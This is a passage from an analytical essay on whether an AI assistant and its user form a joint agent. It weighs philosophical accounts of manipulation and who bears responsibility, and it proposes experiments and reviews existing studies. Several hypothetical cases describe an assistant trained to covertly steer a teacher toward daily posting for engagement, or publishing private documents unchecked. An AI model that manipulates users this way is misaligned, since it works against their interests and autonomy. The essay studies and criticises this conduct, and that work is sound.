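If the dismayed teacher reread her chats and saw how the assistant kept steering her away from the booklet, she would probably say it had manipulated her. Manipulation is influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person, but philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. Most of their accounts describe one party manipulating another, but the teacher and the assistant may not count as two parties if they form one system.

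### Hidden, misleading and careless influence

According to the most popular account, manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, its main defenders, hold that a manipulator intentionally influences people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes choices. Klenk sets out their view in *(Online) Manipulation* in order to criticise it.

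The teacher could see every reply and notice the pattern just by rereading the chats, so it was hardly hidden in this sense, but the reason behind it may have been. Suppose the company trained the assistant to steer people away from projects that end, because customers who finish their booklets cancel their subscriptions. She could not learn that from the chats. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her.

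Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She may know exactly what he is doing. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that if Janice could have resisted, she just acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, her father coerced her.

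Klenk's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the hidden-influence account wrongly makes manipulation depend on how the victim reacts. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that there was no manipulation. It also implies that the same replies would not have been manipulative if the teacher had noticed the pattern in March. Klenk thinks this encourages governments to educate victims when they should be restraining manipulators. One could reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed, but then we are objecting to the attempt, whether or not it stays hidden.

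Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, says that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray by giving her beliefs, desires or emotions that he regards as less than ideal for her. Examples are a false belief and guilt about something that isn't her fault. On this account, a neighbour who sincerely thinks that everyone should publish their family letters is not manipulating the teacher, however often he brings it up. The assistant could manipulate her only if it had a view of what she should want and encouraged her to want something else. Whether a language model has such views depends on how literally we take talk of its beliefs. Noggle's account is easier to apply to the company. If its managers think that posting every day is bad for most customers, and train the assistant to encourage it anyway, they are manipulating those customers.

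On Klenk's account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to use a certain method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. An assistant that aims for a new post every day, and praises the teacher because praise gets posts, meets both conditions even if the archive is good for her. If the assistant instead tells her that two cousins have found each other through the website, because that is a reason to continue, it doesn't meet the second condition.

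A machine can meet Klenk's conditions more easily than Noggle's, because ignoring someone's reasons takes no scheming. It still needs an aim, so an assistant that is enthusiastic about everything out of habit would not count as manipulative. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the earlier word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. His account also covers parents who get small children to do things without explaining why, and he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. To criticise the assistant for manipulation, we would also have to say why it should have cared about the teacher's reasons, perhaps by appealing to her autonomy.

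### Manipulation that nobody planned

These accounts all require a manipulator who intends or aims at something. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider AI systems that might learn to manipulate people without their designers wanting them to. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features, and they describe each in terms that could apply to software. The right-hand column gives invented evidence for each in the archive case:

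| Feature | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person earns the system more reward in training | The company rewarded the model when customers came back the next day |
| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective | When praise stops working, the assistant finds another way to keep her posting |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | She does not know why it avoids the booklet |
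| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | She has no time left for the booklet |

More formally, an incentive to change someone exists when there is a causal path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the change. For the teacher it might be:

$$\text{praise}\rightarrow\text{her wish to post}\rightarrow\text{her return tomorrow}\rightarrow\text{reward}$$

If the company rewarded the model only for correct dates in captions, this path would not exist. Even when the path exists, the system may never learn to use it, for instance because training was too short. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as a separate feature. They suggest looking for it with Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, by checking whether the system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence.

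This notion of intent could also be useful in law. The EU's AI Act restricts techniques that are "purposefully manipulative", and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes reading "purposefully" in this way. A regulator would then have to show only that a system's manipulative behaviour is systematic and not accidental, without having to show that the system reasons as a human does.

Harm is the most contentious feature. A program that chooses maths exercises for pupils has an incentive to change what they believe, and needs one to be useful. Calling one change harmful and another beneficial requires a value judgement, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition can avoid this. The contented teacher has the same archive as the dismayed one, but might not think that it has harmed her.

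If the assistant had all four features, that would be evidence that the archive serves the assistant's aim, or the company's, and is not a joint goal.

### The argument that there is no separate manipulator

Someone who thinks that the pair is a single system could argue that manipulation is impossible within it:

1. Manipulation needs a manipulator who is separate from the target.
2. In a joint system, the AI is not separate from the user.
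3. So nothing the AI does to her is manipulation.

Self-deception is a reason to doubt that manipulation needs a separate manipulator. A man who would rather not know how much he drinks may put his empty bottles in a neighbour's bin, so that his own never looks full. He is influencing his own beliefs and hiding the evidence from himself, which is puzzling because he has to know what he is hiding. One solution is to divide him over time, so that he hides the bottles on Friday and has stopped thinking about them by Sunday. Another is to divide his mind into parts. If either division is enough to make the manipulator separate from the target, then the assistant is certainly separate enough from the teacher.

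Organisations can also manipulate their own members. A firm might hide its plan to close an office so that the staff there keep working hard until the last day. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett discuss the philosopher Jan Slaby's related idea of "mind invasion", in which a workplace shapes its employees' feelings and habits in ways that are bad for them.

The argument therefore depends on an ambiguity in the word "separate". Manipulation requires only that we can tell the manipulator from the target, which we can usually do even when both are parts of a larger whole. We can tell from the logs which words the assistant produced and which the teacher typed.

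A defender could answer that the assistant is part of her mind, as in the extended mind view, and not just a fellow member of a group. Carroll and colleagues warn that clean boundaries between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system can be hard to draw. If we couldn't draw them at all, we couldn't say that the assistant's praise had changed her wishes, because the two would not be distinct. But we can draw them well enough in her case, and even a part of someone's mind can work against her.

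### When part of your thinking serves someone else

Cognitive scaffolding is anything outside a person that changes how much thinking a task takes. If you hang a jacket on the bathroom door in the evening, you don't have to remember to dress smartly in the morning. Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding hostile when it changes a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person doing it and serve those of another agent.

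Their main example is the slot machine. On an honest mechanical machine, players could estimate their chances by watching the reels. On many electronic machines, a random number generator decides the result and the reels only display it. On a hypothetical machine with three reels, each reel has ten visible stops, one of which is a bell, so the chance of three bells seems to be 1 in 1,000. But if the generator chooses from 64 stops per reel, only one of them a bell, the real chance is 1 in 262,144. Designers can also assign many of the losing stops to the places on either side of the bell, so that players often seem to have just missed. The reels are part of how a player decides whether to continue, and their design steers her toward the choice that benefits the casino.

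The same thing could happen with Otto's notebook. Suppose a shopkeeper secretly replaces the museum's address in it with his shop's. Otto arrives at the shop believing it is the museum. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the shopkeeper has tampered with his mind, which seems worse than lying to him. So even if the assistant is part of the teacher's mind, the company can manipulate her through it. The argument shows at most that the assistant is not the manipulator.

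The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that hostile scaffolding is common. Altering the maps in an underground station to mislead one passenger, for example, would be expensive and would rarely benefit whoever did it. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino controls the whole environment, tracks each player and profits from anyone who stays. *All 'Dark patterns' Are 'Hostile patterns'* (Timms, 2025) extends the idea of hostility to digital interfaces in general. The teacher's shared folder is more like Otto's notebook than a station map, because only she relies on it and the company's software can write to it.

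Timms and Spurrett add a condition to exclude people who benefit by luck. Suppose someone spends so long arranging her time-management app that a competitor beats her to a contract. The app is hostile only if the competitor is "in the loop", for example because he recommended it in the hope that it would slow her down. The company that trains the assistant and collects the subscription is in the loop, but a rival website that gains readers whenever the teacher posts something dull is not.

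Hostile scaffolding does not require a manipulator who understands what it is doing. Timms and Spurrett developed the idea partly from biology. A cuckoo chick gets other birds to feed it by exploiting the signals they respond to in their own young, and it does this without any opinion about what those birds should want. In Spain, rufous bush chats brought more food to their own chicks when researchers dyed the chicks' mouths orange like a cuckoo's.

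### Could a pair manipulate its own member?

In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would estimate how much each player could lose before giving up. Shortly before players reached this "pain point", a "Luck Ambassador" would bring them vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, and casinos have since turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

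An assistant with six months of notes might be good at predicting what would upset the teacher in particular. Suppose she misses two evenings, and the assistant shows her a message from a reader who would be sad to see the archive end. She posts again the next day. The obvious explanation is that the assistant's training led it to do this. If it would do the same with other users, the manipulator is the assistant or the company.

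In another invented version, the pressure comes from both sides. Every evening she asks how many days in a row they have posted, and the assistant tells her. When she tires of counting, she asks what the readers would think if she stopped, and it answers with their thank-you messages. Whenever one kind of pressure fades, their conversation produces another, though neither of them is trying to keep her posting.

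To say literally that the pair is manipulating her, we would need to establish several things:

- The archive is a joint goal.
- The pressure on her serves that goal. If she were about to post anyway, it should ease off, and if the counting stopped working, something else should replace it.
- The pressure works on her in a way that is manipulative.

The pair could most easily count as manipulative on Klenk's account, because a pair with a goal has an aim in a minimal sense and can easily disregard her reasons. On Noggle's account, the pair would also need a view of what she ought to want, and it is hard to see where that view would come from except her or the assistant. The hidden-influence account requires the pair to hide from her something she is helping to do, which raises the puzzle of self-deception again. The pressure could count as hostile scaffolding only if the pair had interests.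 Timms and Spurrett allow success at a task to define an interest, so a pair whose task is the daily post might have an interest in getting it online.

There are simpler explanations, though. She may have asked about the readers because part of her wanted a push, as people do when they tell their friends they have quit smoking. Or the company may have trained its models to answer doubts with encouragement because this keeps customers. If either explanation predicts her evenings as well as the claim that the pair is manipulating her, that claim is only a figure of speech.

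### Who can be responsible

Suppose the assistant posted the cousin's divorce papers while the teacher was asleep, and the cousin wants to know whom to blame.

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, considers groups with both human and AI members, such as a future Boeing in which AI systems do much of the engineering and inspection. He starts from the common view that an agent is culpable only if it has some moral understanding. A dog that dirties the carpet lacks this understanding, and many philosophers think present AI systems lack it too. A company can have it through its human members. Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group is culpable for an act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in producing it.

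He does not say in detail what part they must play. If the teacher reads every post before it goes online, the pair probably meets his condition. If the assistant publishes from a folder that she never checks, the pair may be no more culpable than the dog. The teacher could still be to blame for setting up the assistant that way, and the company for offering the option.

Storrs-Fox thinks that blaming individuals is sometimes not enough. His example is the British scandal in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. So many people contributed that each one's share of the blame might be small, although the harm was appalling. He also argues that we often can't blame the human members of a human-AI group as a group of their own, because they don't form one, just as the left-handed employees of a company don't.

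These arguments work less well for a pair, because the teacher is its only human member. The problem of many people each contributing a little is more likely to arise at the company, where one team adds long-term memory, another adds scheduled posting, and a third rewards the model for keeping people interested. But the company is already a group agent, with many humans who can understand moral matters, so we can blame it without assuming the pair is an agent too.

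List holds that an intentional agent is not automatically a moral agent. A moral agent must meet a higher standard, as adult humans do by being able to reason about what they ought to do. He tentatively argues that AI systems could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions, as he thinks companies can be. By his standard, a human-AI pair would not be responsible for the divorce papers just because it had a goal.

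List thinks regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes uses only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or if an arrangement transfers liability for what they do. The stakes are much lower for a family archive, but a company could still agree in advance to compensate anyone harmed by posts that no human had checked.

### Finding the cause and assigning the blame

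The case for speaking of a joint agent is that it can help us find the cause of harms that no individual intended. Neither the teacher nor the assistant set out to embarrass the cousin, so an investigator who looked only for a culprit might find two minor oversights and miss the pair's need for a daily post. Storrs-Fox also hopes that mixed groups can help close "responsibility gaps", where it seems that nobody can reasonably be held responsible for something an AI system does. If the system acts as a member of a suitably organised group, we can hold the group responsible.

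The case against is that blaming the pair would be very convenient for a company. The pair has no money of its own, so any fine would come out of the teacher's savings. The company could say that the archive emerged from the interaction and that nobody designed it. This might be true, but the company chose to have the assistant suggest next steps, remember everything and publish without asking. Carroll and colleagues warn against using their terms this way. They say that attributing intent to an AI system does not absolve its designers, who remain responsible for its safety even when its behaviour is hard to predict.

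Both sides can be right, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Working with a partner does not halve a burglar's guilt, and blaming the pair need not reduce the blame on the company, though the company would probably argue that it does. It is safer to use the idea of a joint agent to work out what went wrong, and then to ask what the teacher and the company each chose and could have foreseen. The first time an assistant publishes someone's divorce papers, the company might reasonably say it had no idea this could happen, but after a hundred such cases it would be responsible for leaving the feature switched on.

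## Experiments that would separate a joint goal from ordinary influence

Researchers could recruit several hundred people with projects like the teacher's and vary one thing at a time, though nobody can rerun her year without the assistant to see whether she would still have built an archive. In an invented experiment with invented results, each volunteer asks an assistant to help make a printed booklet of family recipes. The researchers watch for a public recipe site that keeps gaining new posts, an outcome nobody asked for, and call it G.

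### What each explanation predicts

G might be a goal of the user, of the AI or its developer, or of the user and AI as a pair. It might also come from drift or from a replicating pattern, such as a prompt that people keep copying.

| Explanation | Does it take both to start G? | Do recorded messages work as well? | Is there synergy? | Who gets round obstacles to G? | What happens when they separate? | Replacing what ends G? |
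|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own goal | No | She pursues G either way | Possibly | The user | She carries on | The user |
| Goal acquired through influence | Yes | Often | Possibly | The user | She carries on | The user |
| Goal of the AI or developer | Only if the AI needs her help | Often | Possibly | The AI | She stops, but the AI pursues G with others | The AI or its notes |
| Joint goal | Yes | Usually not | Probably | The pair, but neither member alone | Both stop, then resume on reunion | Either member |
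| Replicating pattern | It takes the text and someone to act on it | Yes, if they contain the text | Possibly | Nobody, though altered copies may spread | G continues wherever the text goes | The text |
| Drift | Usually | Sometimes | Possibly | Nobody | G fades and may not return | Any part |

A joint goal has to pass several tests together, because no single column is enough to identify one. A goal acquired through influence also takes both parties to start, and a habit that someone has only in the assistant's company would also stop when the assistant is absent and resume when it returns.

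### Removing one member

The simplest test measures how often G occurs when one member is missing. Some volunteers make their booklets alone, with the same time and website tools as everyone else. Some copies of the assistant work with a scripted user, a program that sends messages the researchers wrote in advance. The other volunteers work with the assistant as usual.

Suppose that G is reached by 10 per cent of the volunteers working alone, 15 per cent of the assistants with scripted users, and 60 per cent of the pairs. If the members' contributions simply added up, 25 per cent of the pairs would reach G, which is 35 points below the 60 per cent that do. Treating the contributions as two independent chances gives a similar prediction of $1-0.9\times0.85$, or 23.5 per cent.

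Persuasion could also make an outcome more likely when a person and an AI interact than when either acts alone. A holiday brochure can't book a hotel by itself, and few people book a hotel they have never heard of, but some people book one after reading the brochure. This doesn't mean the tourist and the brochure have a joint goal.

The result also depends on the script. A scripted user that answers "yes, please" to everything shows where the assistant's suggestions lead when nobody resists them, while one that keeps asking about the booklet shows whether the assistant pushes for a website anyway. If 60 per cent of assistants reached G with the agreeable script, the assistants' own tendencies might explain most of what the pairs did. It would also help to give some volunteers a human helper, because a friend who came round every week might lead just as many people to start a recipe site.

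*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses part of this design. Participants made some decisions without an AI, some after talking to a chatbot about as flattering as ordinary products, and some after talking to a more sycophantic one. The researchers also randomly assigned GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o to run the chatbot, so they could separate the effect of the flattery from that of the model. But each conversation lasted at most four minutes, far too short for a pair to develop routines.

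### Replacing the conversation with a recording

In a yoked control, one participant receives what another participant's behaviour produced. Here, a volunteer would read the messages that the assistant wrote to another user with a similar project, in the same order and at the same pace. *Dyadic* (2026), a platform for conversation research, lets researchers set how long an AI waits before replying, so they could match the timing.

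Suppose 60 per cent of volunteers in live conversations reach G, compared with 55 per cent of those who read recordings. Live exchange would then add only 5 points, and most of the effect would come from what the messages contain, as with a cookbook. With 100 people in each group, however, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points either way. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect it reliably.

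A much lower figure for the recordings would be hard to interpret, because recorded messages soon stop making sense. A volunteer who has typed out a soup recipe might get a reply praising her cake and give up on the project. A fairer comparison would use an assistant that can see each user's recipes but not her replies. Even if G still depended on live exchange, that would not establish a joint goal, since ordinary influence can depend on it too, as when a salesman adapts to each customer.

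Researchers could also use recordings to test what keeps G going once it has started. They could let live pairs build their sites, then switch half of the users to recordings just before the website fails. A pair might need live exchange to recover from the failure even if a recording would have been enough to get the site started.

Experiments can also measure which way influence flows during a live exchange. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) simulated a user, a machine and their environment, and measured influence with transfer entropy. This is how much one variable's past helps predict a second variable's future, beyond what can be predicted from the second's own past. In some settings, they concluded that the simulated user and machine formed a single individual. In another, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it,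 which they called parasitic.

The model has not yet been calibrated with data from real users, and it measures coupling rather than goals. One-way influence also isn't enough to make something a parasite. For example, the wind turns a weathervane without being affected by it, but the weathervane isn't exploiting the wind.

### Information that neither member has alone

Synergy is information about an outcome that is available from two sources together and from neither alone. The standard example is exclusive-or, a rule whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A staircase light with a switch at each end can work this way, so that it is on whenever the switches are in different positions. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. If you know the position of only one switch, you still have a 50 per cent chance of guessing whether the light is on. If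 you know both, you are always right. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the switches and $Y$ for the light,

$$I(X_1;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=0,\qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1\ \text{bit}$$

All the information that the two switches' positions give about whether the light is on is synergy, since it takes both positions to tell. But the switches do not have the goal of lighting the stairs, because neither does anything when the bulb burns out.

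Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a general way of separating synergy from other kinds of information, now known as partial information decomposition. For a human $H$, an AI $A$ and an outcome $Y$, it divides the total into four parts:

$$I(H,A;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}(H)+\mathrm{Un}(A)+\mathrm{Syn}$$

$\mathrm{Red}$ is redundant information, which we could get from either source. $\mathrm{Un}(H)$ and $\mathrm{Un}(A)$ are the information unique to the human and to the AI, and $\mathrm{Syn}$ is the synergy. We can calculate the total information, the information from $H$ alone, and the information from $A$ alone, but these three quantities are not enough to determine all four terms. We also need a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use.

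The choice of measure can change the amount of synergy considerably. Suppose a post appears only if the user supplies a recipe and the assistant publishes it, and each acts on half of the evenings, independently of the other. Together, their actions give 0.81 bits of information about whether there is a post. If redundancy is defined, as it commonly is, as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two actions give separately, the synergy is 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a different measure for the same case and get 0.31 bits.

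Under some definitions, two people who have never met can have synergy. Suppose each tosses a coin once and writes down that result every day. Together, today's notes give two bits of information about tomorrow's, one from each person. Williams and Beer's measure counts one bit as redundant because both people's notes give the same amount of information, even though it is about different coins. It therefore counts the other bit as synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy, and it proposes an alternative.

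Even a perfect measure of synergy would not separate a joint goal from ordinary influence. Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy by definition when an AI draws out knowledge that a person already had but could not produce alone, because the information appears only when the two interact. By the same reasoning, a wish that the assistant drew out of the teacher would count as synergy, even though the wish was her own.

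### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten AI agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. To reach a target such as 157, their guesses have to differ, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten.

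The main experiment had 600 groups of agents, all running GPT-4.1. In 200 groups, the agents received only the rules and a suggested strategy. In another 200, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the remaining 200, the agents had personas and instructions to think about what the others might guess.

One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well its members do:

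$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target. A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information once for each agent that carries it.

Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups scored significantly on this measure at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance, but the combined evidence from all the groups was highly significant. On another measure, based on how well two agents' guesses together predict their next guesses, about 32 per cent of groups had significant synergy. But when Riedl sorted the guesses more finely and compared the groups with simulated agents that do not coordinate, only the groups told to think about each other still had significant synergy.

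The three kinds of group solved the puzzle about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both. Riedl interprets this as a combination of complementary roles and a shared aim.

None of this is evidence of a joint goal, because every agent was instructed to help the group reach the number. The group was pursuing a goal that each member already had. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since it occurs in much simpler systems.

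Riedl's checks are more useful than the results for studying human-AI pairs. One check shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps each round's total the same but breaks up any lasting roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but stops it from lining up with the others'. Researchers could similarly compare a user's messages with the assistant's messages from a week later. If the measured synergy stayed the same, something other than their responses to each other would explain it, such as both being busier at weekends.

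The estimates also need a lot of data. Riedl could combine hundreds of short games, while the teacher and her assistant have only one history. Human-AI pairs are also lopsided. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) found synergy among 667 people working on problems with an AI, but Riedl and Rosas conclude from the same research that only the human was adapting. They add that a study with a single AI partner cannot isolate an effect specific to one pairing. Such a study can show who works well with that AI, but not who would have done better with another.

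### Putting obstacles in the way

To find out whether a pair is pursuing G or just producing it, researchers can interfere in three ways:

- They block the usual route. For example, the website stops accepting recipes.
- They change what actions lead to. The "publish" button now saves a private draft, and the "save draft" button publishes.
- They undo some of the progress by removing ten recipes from the site.

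A pair pursuing G should find another website, switch buttons and put the recipes back, whereas a pair with only a habit of posting would keep pressing "publish" every evening. Swapping the buttons, like Kenton and colleagues' test of the mouse, reveals whether behaviour depends on its consequences.

Most assistants will offer to fix an error when they see an error message, whatever they or their users want, so the obstacles should not trigger one. If the site looks normal to the user but no longer appears in searches, the pair will discover this only if one of them checks whether people can still find the recipes.

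What the pair do next can also show that they were pursuing something other than G. If they move to another website, they may want readers. If they print the recipes and mail them to relatives, they probably care more about the family having them. If they forget the recipes and start planning a garden together, they may have valued the evenings more than the site.

If a user and an assistant find a new way to reach a goal, that is evidence of a joint goal only if neither one's own goals call for it. Researchers could ask each user beforehand whether she wants a recipe site and whether she would give up a free evening to save it. They could also test a copy of the assistant with the same notes and obstacle but a scripted user. Pairs would provide evidence of a joint goal if they saved the site together even though the user had said she would not make the effort and the copy did nothing to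 save it.

Suppose 40 out of 100 pairs save their sites. In 30 of them, the user had said she wanted the site. In another 7, the assistant also saved it with the scripted user. This leaves 3 pairs that might have a joint goal. But if the questionnaire misses one in eleven users who want their site, it would identify only 30 of 33 such users, and the other 3 could account for all the remaining pairs. The researchers would have to rule out this much error before attributing a joint goal to any of them.

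### Separating and reuniting them

After three months, the researchers separate the users from their assistants for a month. If a user keeps adding recipes and works around new obstacles on her own, her goals have changed, and G is not a joint goal, however it began.

If a user stops during the separation, she may still want to continue but lack the means. Each user should have a plain assistant during this period that carries out her instructions but has no notes about her and makes no suggestions. If she could run the site with a one-sentence instruction each day and doesn't, we have better evidence that she does not want it enough to pursue it alone.

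Suppose she stops posting, and the two start again on the first evening after the reunion. A joint goal predicts this, but her posting might just depend on context. Some people smoke only when they are out with friends. They stop on Sunday and start again on Friday because each of them wants a cigarette when the others light up, so we don't need to say that the group has the goal of smoking.

Researchers could test for the simplest habits by placing an obstacle in the user's way on the evening of the reunion. If the familiar chat window merely sets off a routine, she will probably go through the usual steps and stop when they fail. If she works around the obstacle, she may still have a wish that she has only in the assistant's company. Similarly, a smoker whose craving is set off by being in a pub may walk to a shop if the cigarette machine is empty. The researchers could then pause the session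 and ask her privately whether she wants to save the site. If she says yes, and would do it herself at that moment, the goal is hers, at least for that evening.

### Swapping the user, the model and the notes

Separation shows what happens without a partner, while a swap shows whether a different partner would do. A pair has at least three parts that researchers can exchange: the user, the model and the memory, including any shared files. With an original and a replacement for each, there are eight combinations. Four of them might give these results:

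| User | Model | Notes and files | Obstacles after which they restore G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 60% |
| Original | New | Original | 55% |
| Original | Original | Blank | 20% |
| New | Original | Original | 15% |

Here the model hardly matters. G depends mostly on the combination of this user and these notes, which fits a joint goal if we count the notes as part of the pair. If the new user had also restored G after 60 per cent of the obstacles, the goal would seem to be in the notes, and the AI would be pursuing it with whichever user it had. If the notes contained a prompt copied from the internet that had the same effect in thousands of other pairs, the replicating pattern would be a better explanation.

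Researchers can swap the model without asking participants to repeat their conversations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reruns messages that people had already sent, along with the earlier conversation, using different models. Since the person's words and the history stay the same, any change in the reply comes from the model. But a replay can't show how the person would have answered the new reply, so it tests only one turn, not the continuing exchange between the person and the model.

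Companies sometimes make a swap on a much larger scale when they retire a model. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, one reader argues that new cases of spiral personas stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. This suggests that the behaviour came from that model rather than from the personas themselves, as *The Rise of Parasitic AI* argues. A forum moderator estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. These are impressions rather than systematic counts, and people may have lost interest for other reasons.

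### One protocol

These tests work better together than separately. A combined study might go as follows:

1. Recruit 400 adults with harmless projects such as recipe booklets or lists of local birds. Tell them that the AI may influence what they want, that the researchers will sometimes interfere with the tools, and that they can leave at any time with everything they have made.
2. Measure each member's goals before they meet. Ask the users what they want and what they would give up for it. Run the assistant with many scripted users, and examine the developer's instructions.
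3. Assign most users at random to work with the assistant for three months. The rest work alone, with a human helper or with recorded messages.
4. Have people who do not know the purpose of the study read the logs. For each pair, they name one outcome it seems to be pursuing and a similar one it does not. Measure the members' goals again.
5. Write down both outcomes and the rule for interpreting the results before creating any obstacles.
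6. Give the pairs a series of new obstacles. Give the same ones to the users with a plain assistant, and to the assistants with scripted users.
7. Separate the pairs for a month, reunite them, and swap the users, models and notes. Then explain the whole study to the participants and return their work.

The researchers name the outcome only after three months because they can't predict which goals will emerge. They have to choose it before the obstacles begin, or they could treat whatever each pair ended up doing as its goal. They also need the comparison outcome because a pair that repairs everything that breaks may just tend to repair things, whether or not it has the named outcome as a goal.

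Much of this is technically practical. *HARP* (2026), for example, is a platform that lets researchers control the instructions, tone, response length and background information of a live language model. Keeping hundreds of people involved for five months would be harder. Even projects that seem harmless can hurt people, since a participant may become attached to an assistant and miss it badly during the separation. The researchers should work on copies of people's recipes and keep other people's private information off the sites.

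*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a study of artificial agents, is a useful model for the decision rule. The study set its rule before anyone looked at the results of its yoked control. Among other conditions, an effect at least half the normal size counted in favour of the hypothesis, an effect at most a fifth of the normal size counted against it, and anything in between was inconclusive.

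A similar rule could compare the pair with its members. If either member alone restores G at least half as often as the pair does, the researchers treat G as that member's goal. If both members alone restore G less than a fifth as often as the pair, the pair passes. For a pair that recovers from 60 per cent of obstacles, those limits are 30 and 12 per cent. If the swap results of 15 and 20 per cent came from tests of the members alone, they would fall between the limits and leave the question undecided.

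The rule also needs to work for individual pairs, because an average over hundreds of pairs could hide a few that have a joint goal. Suppose pairs with no joint goal recover from 10 per cent of obstacles, and each recovery is independent of the others. Then only about one such pair in 2,300 would recover from five or more obstacles out of eight. In practice the recoveries won't be independent, since a user who is good with computers will get round many obstacles, so the researchers would need a stricter threshold.

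### What would refute a joint goal, and what would stay open

The clearest refutation of a joint goal would be if the user worked without the assistant for a month and got around new obstacles to G as reliably as the pair did, because G would then be her own goal. It would be equally decisive if the assistant did the same with unrelated users, because G would then be the AI's or the developer's goal. If the pair stops when something blocks its usual route, despite a fair chance to notice the obstacle, there is little reason to think that anything has G as a goal.

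A pair that passed every test would be the best evidence so far for a joint goal, but a critic could still object that the user herself wants G whenever she is with the assistant. Asking her privately helps only if she knows what she wants. If she says she just wants to do whatever the site needs, adding more obstacles won't show whether G is her own goal or the pair's, because she would help in either case.

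The measurements could also create some of the goals they are meant to detect. Someone who had never thought of a public recipe site might start to want one after a researcher asks whether she would give up an evening for it. The researchers could skip the early questions for half of the users and check whether those users reach G less often. But they would then know less about what those users wanted at the start, which they need to know to tell a joint goal from one the user had all along.

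## What existing studies of people and chatbots show

Researchers have already run parts of the protocol for detecting joint goals, mostly in studies of other questions. Two sets of experiments compare people who worked with an AI system to people who did not. One study of chat logs covers far more conversations than any experiment could, and two more detailed studies follow people who used a chatbot for days or weeks. All five provide evidence about how people and AI systems affect each other, but they differ in how useful they are for distinguishing a joint goal from ordinary influence.

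### A bias that grows as it is passed on

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

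The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When answers have little to do with the faces, a program can't learn much from the faces and does better by favouring the more common answer. To check this, the researchers trained the program on correct answers with 3 per cent switched to "more sad", and it picked up a bias of exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias towards "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time.

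Fifty new people then did the task with the program trained on human answers. On each trial they answered, saw the program's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on 33 per cent of the trials where the program disagreed. More tellingly, the answers they gave before seeing the program's also shifted. They had said "more sad" half the time when working alone, but said it 61 per cent of the time by the last block of trials with the program.

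People who instead saw other people's answers did not become more biased. Those who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person ended at 55 per cent, as did those who saw human answers labelled as an AI's. So the bias depended on both the partner's answers and what people thought the partner was.

The feedback loop in these experiments runs from one group of people to a program and then to a different group. The program did not learn from the person using it, and it would have given the same answer to a set of faces whoever was watching. Everyone in the last group was therefore in something like the recorded-message condition, and their judgement still shifted. The program was also biased before they used it. Both facts suggest ordinary influence, and there was no goal to attribute to anyone, since nobody was trying to see sad faces.

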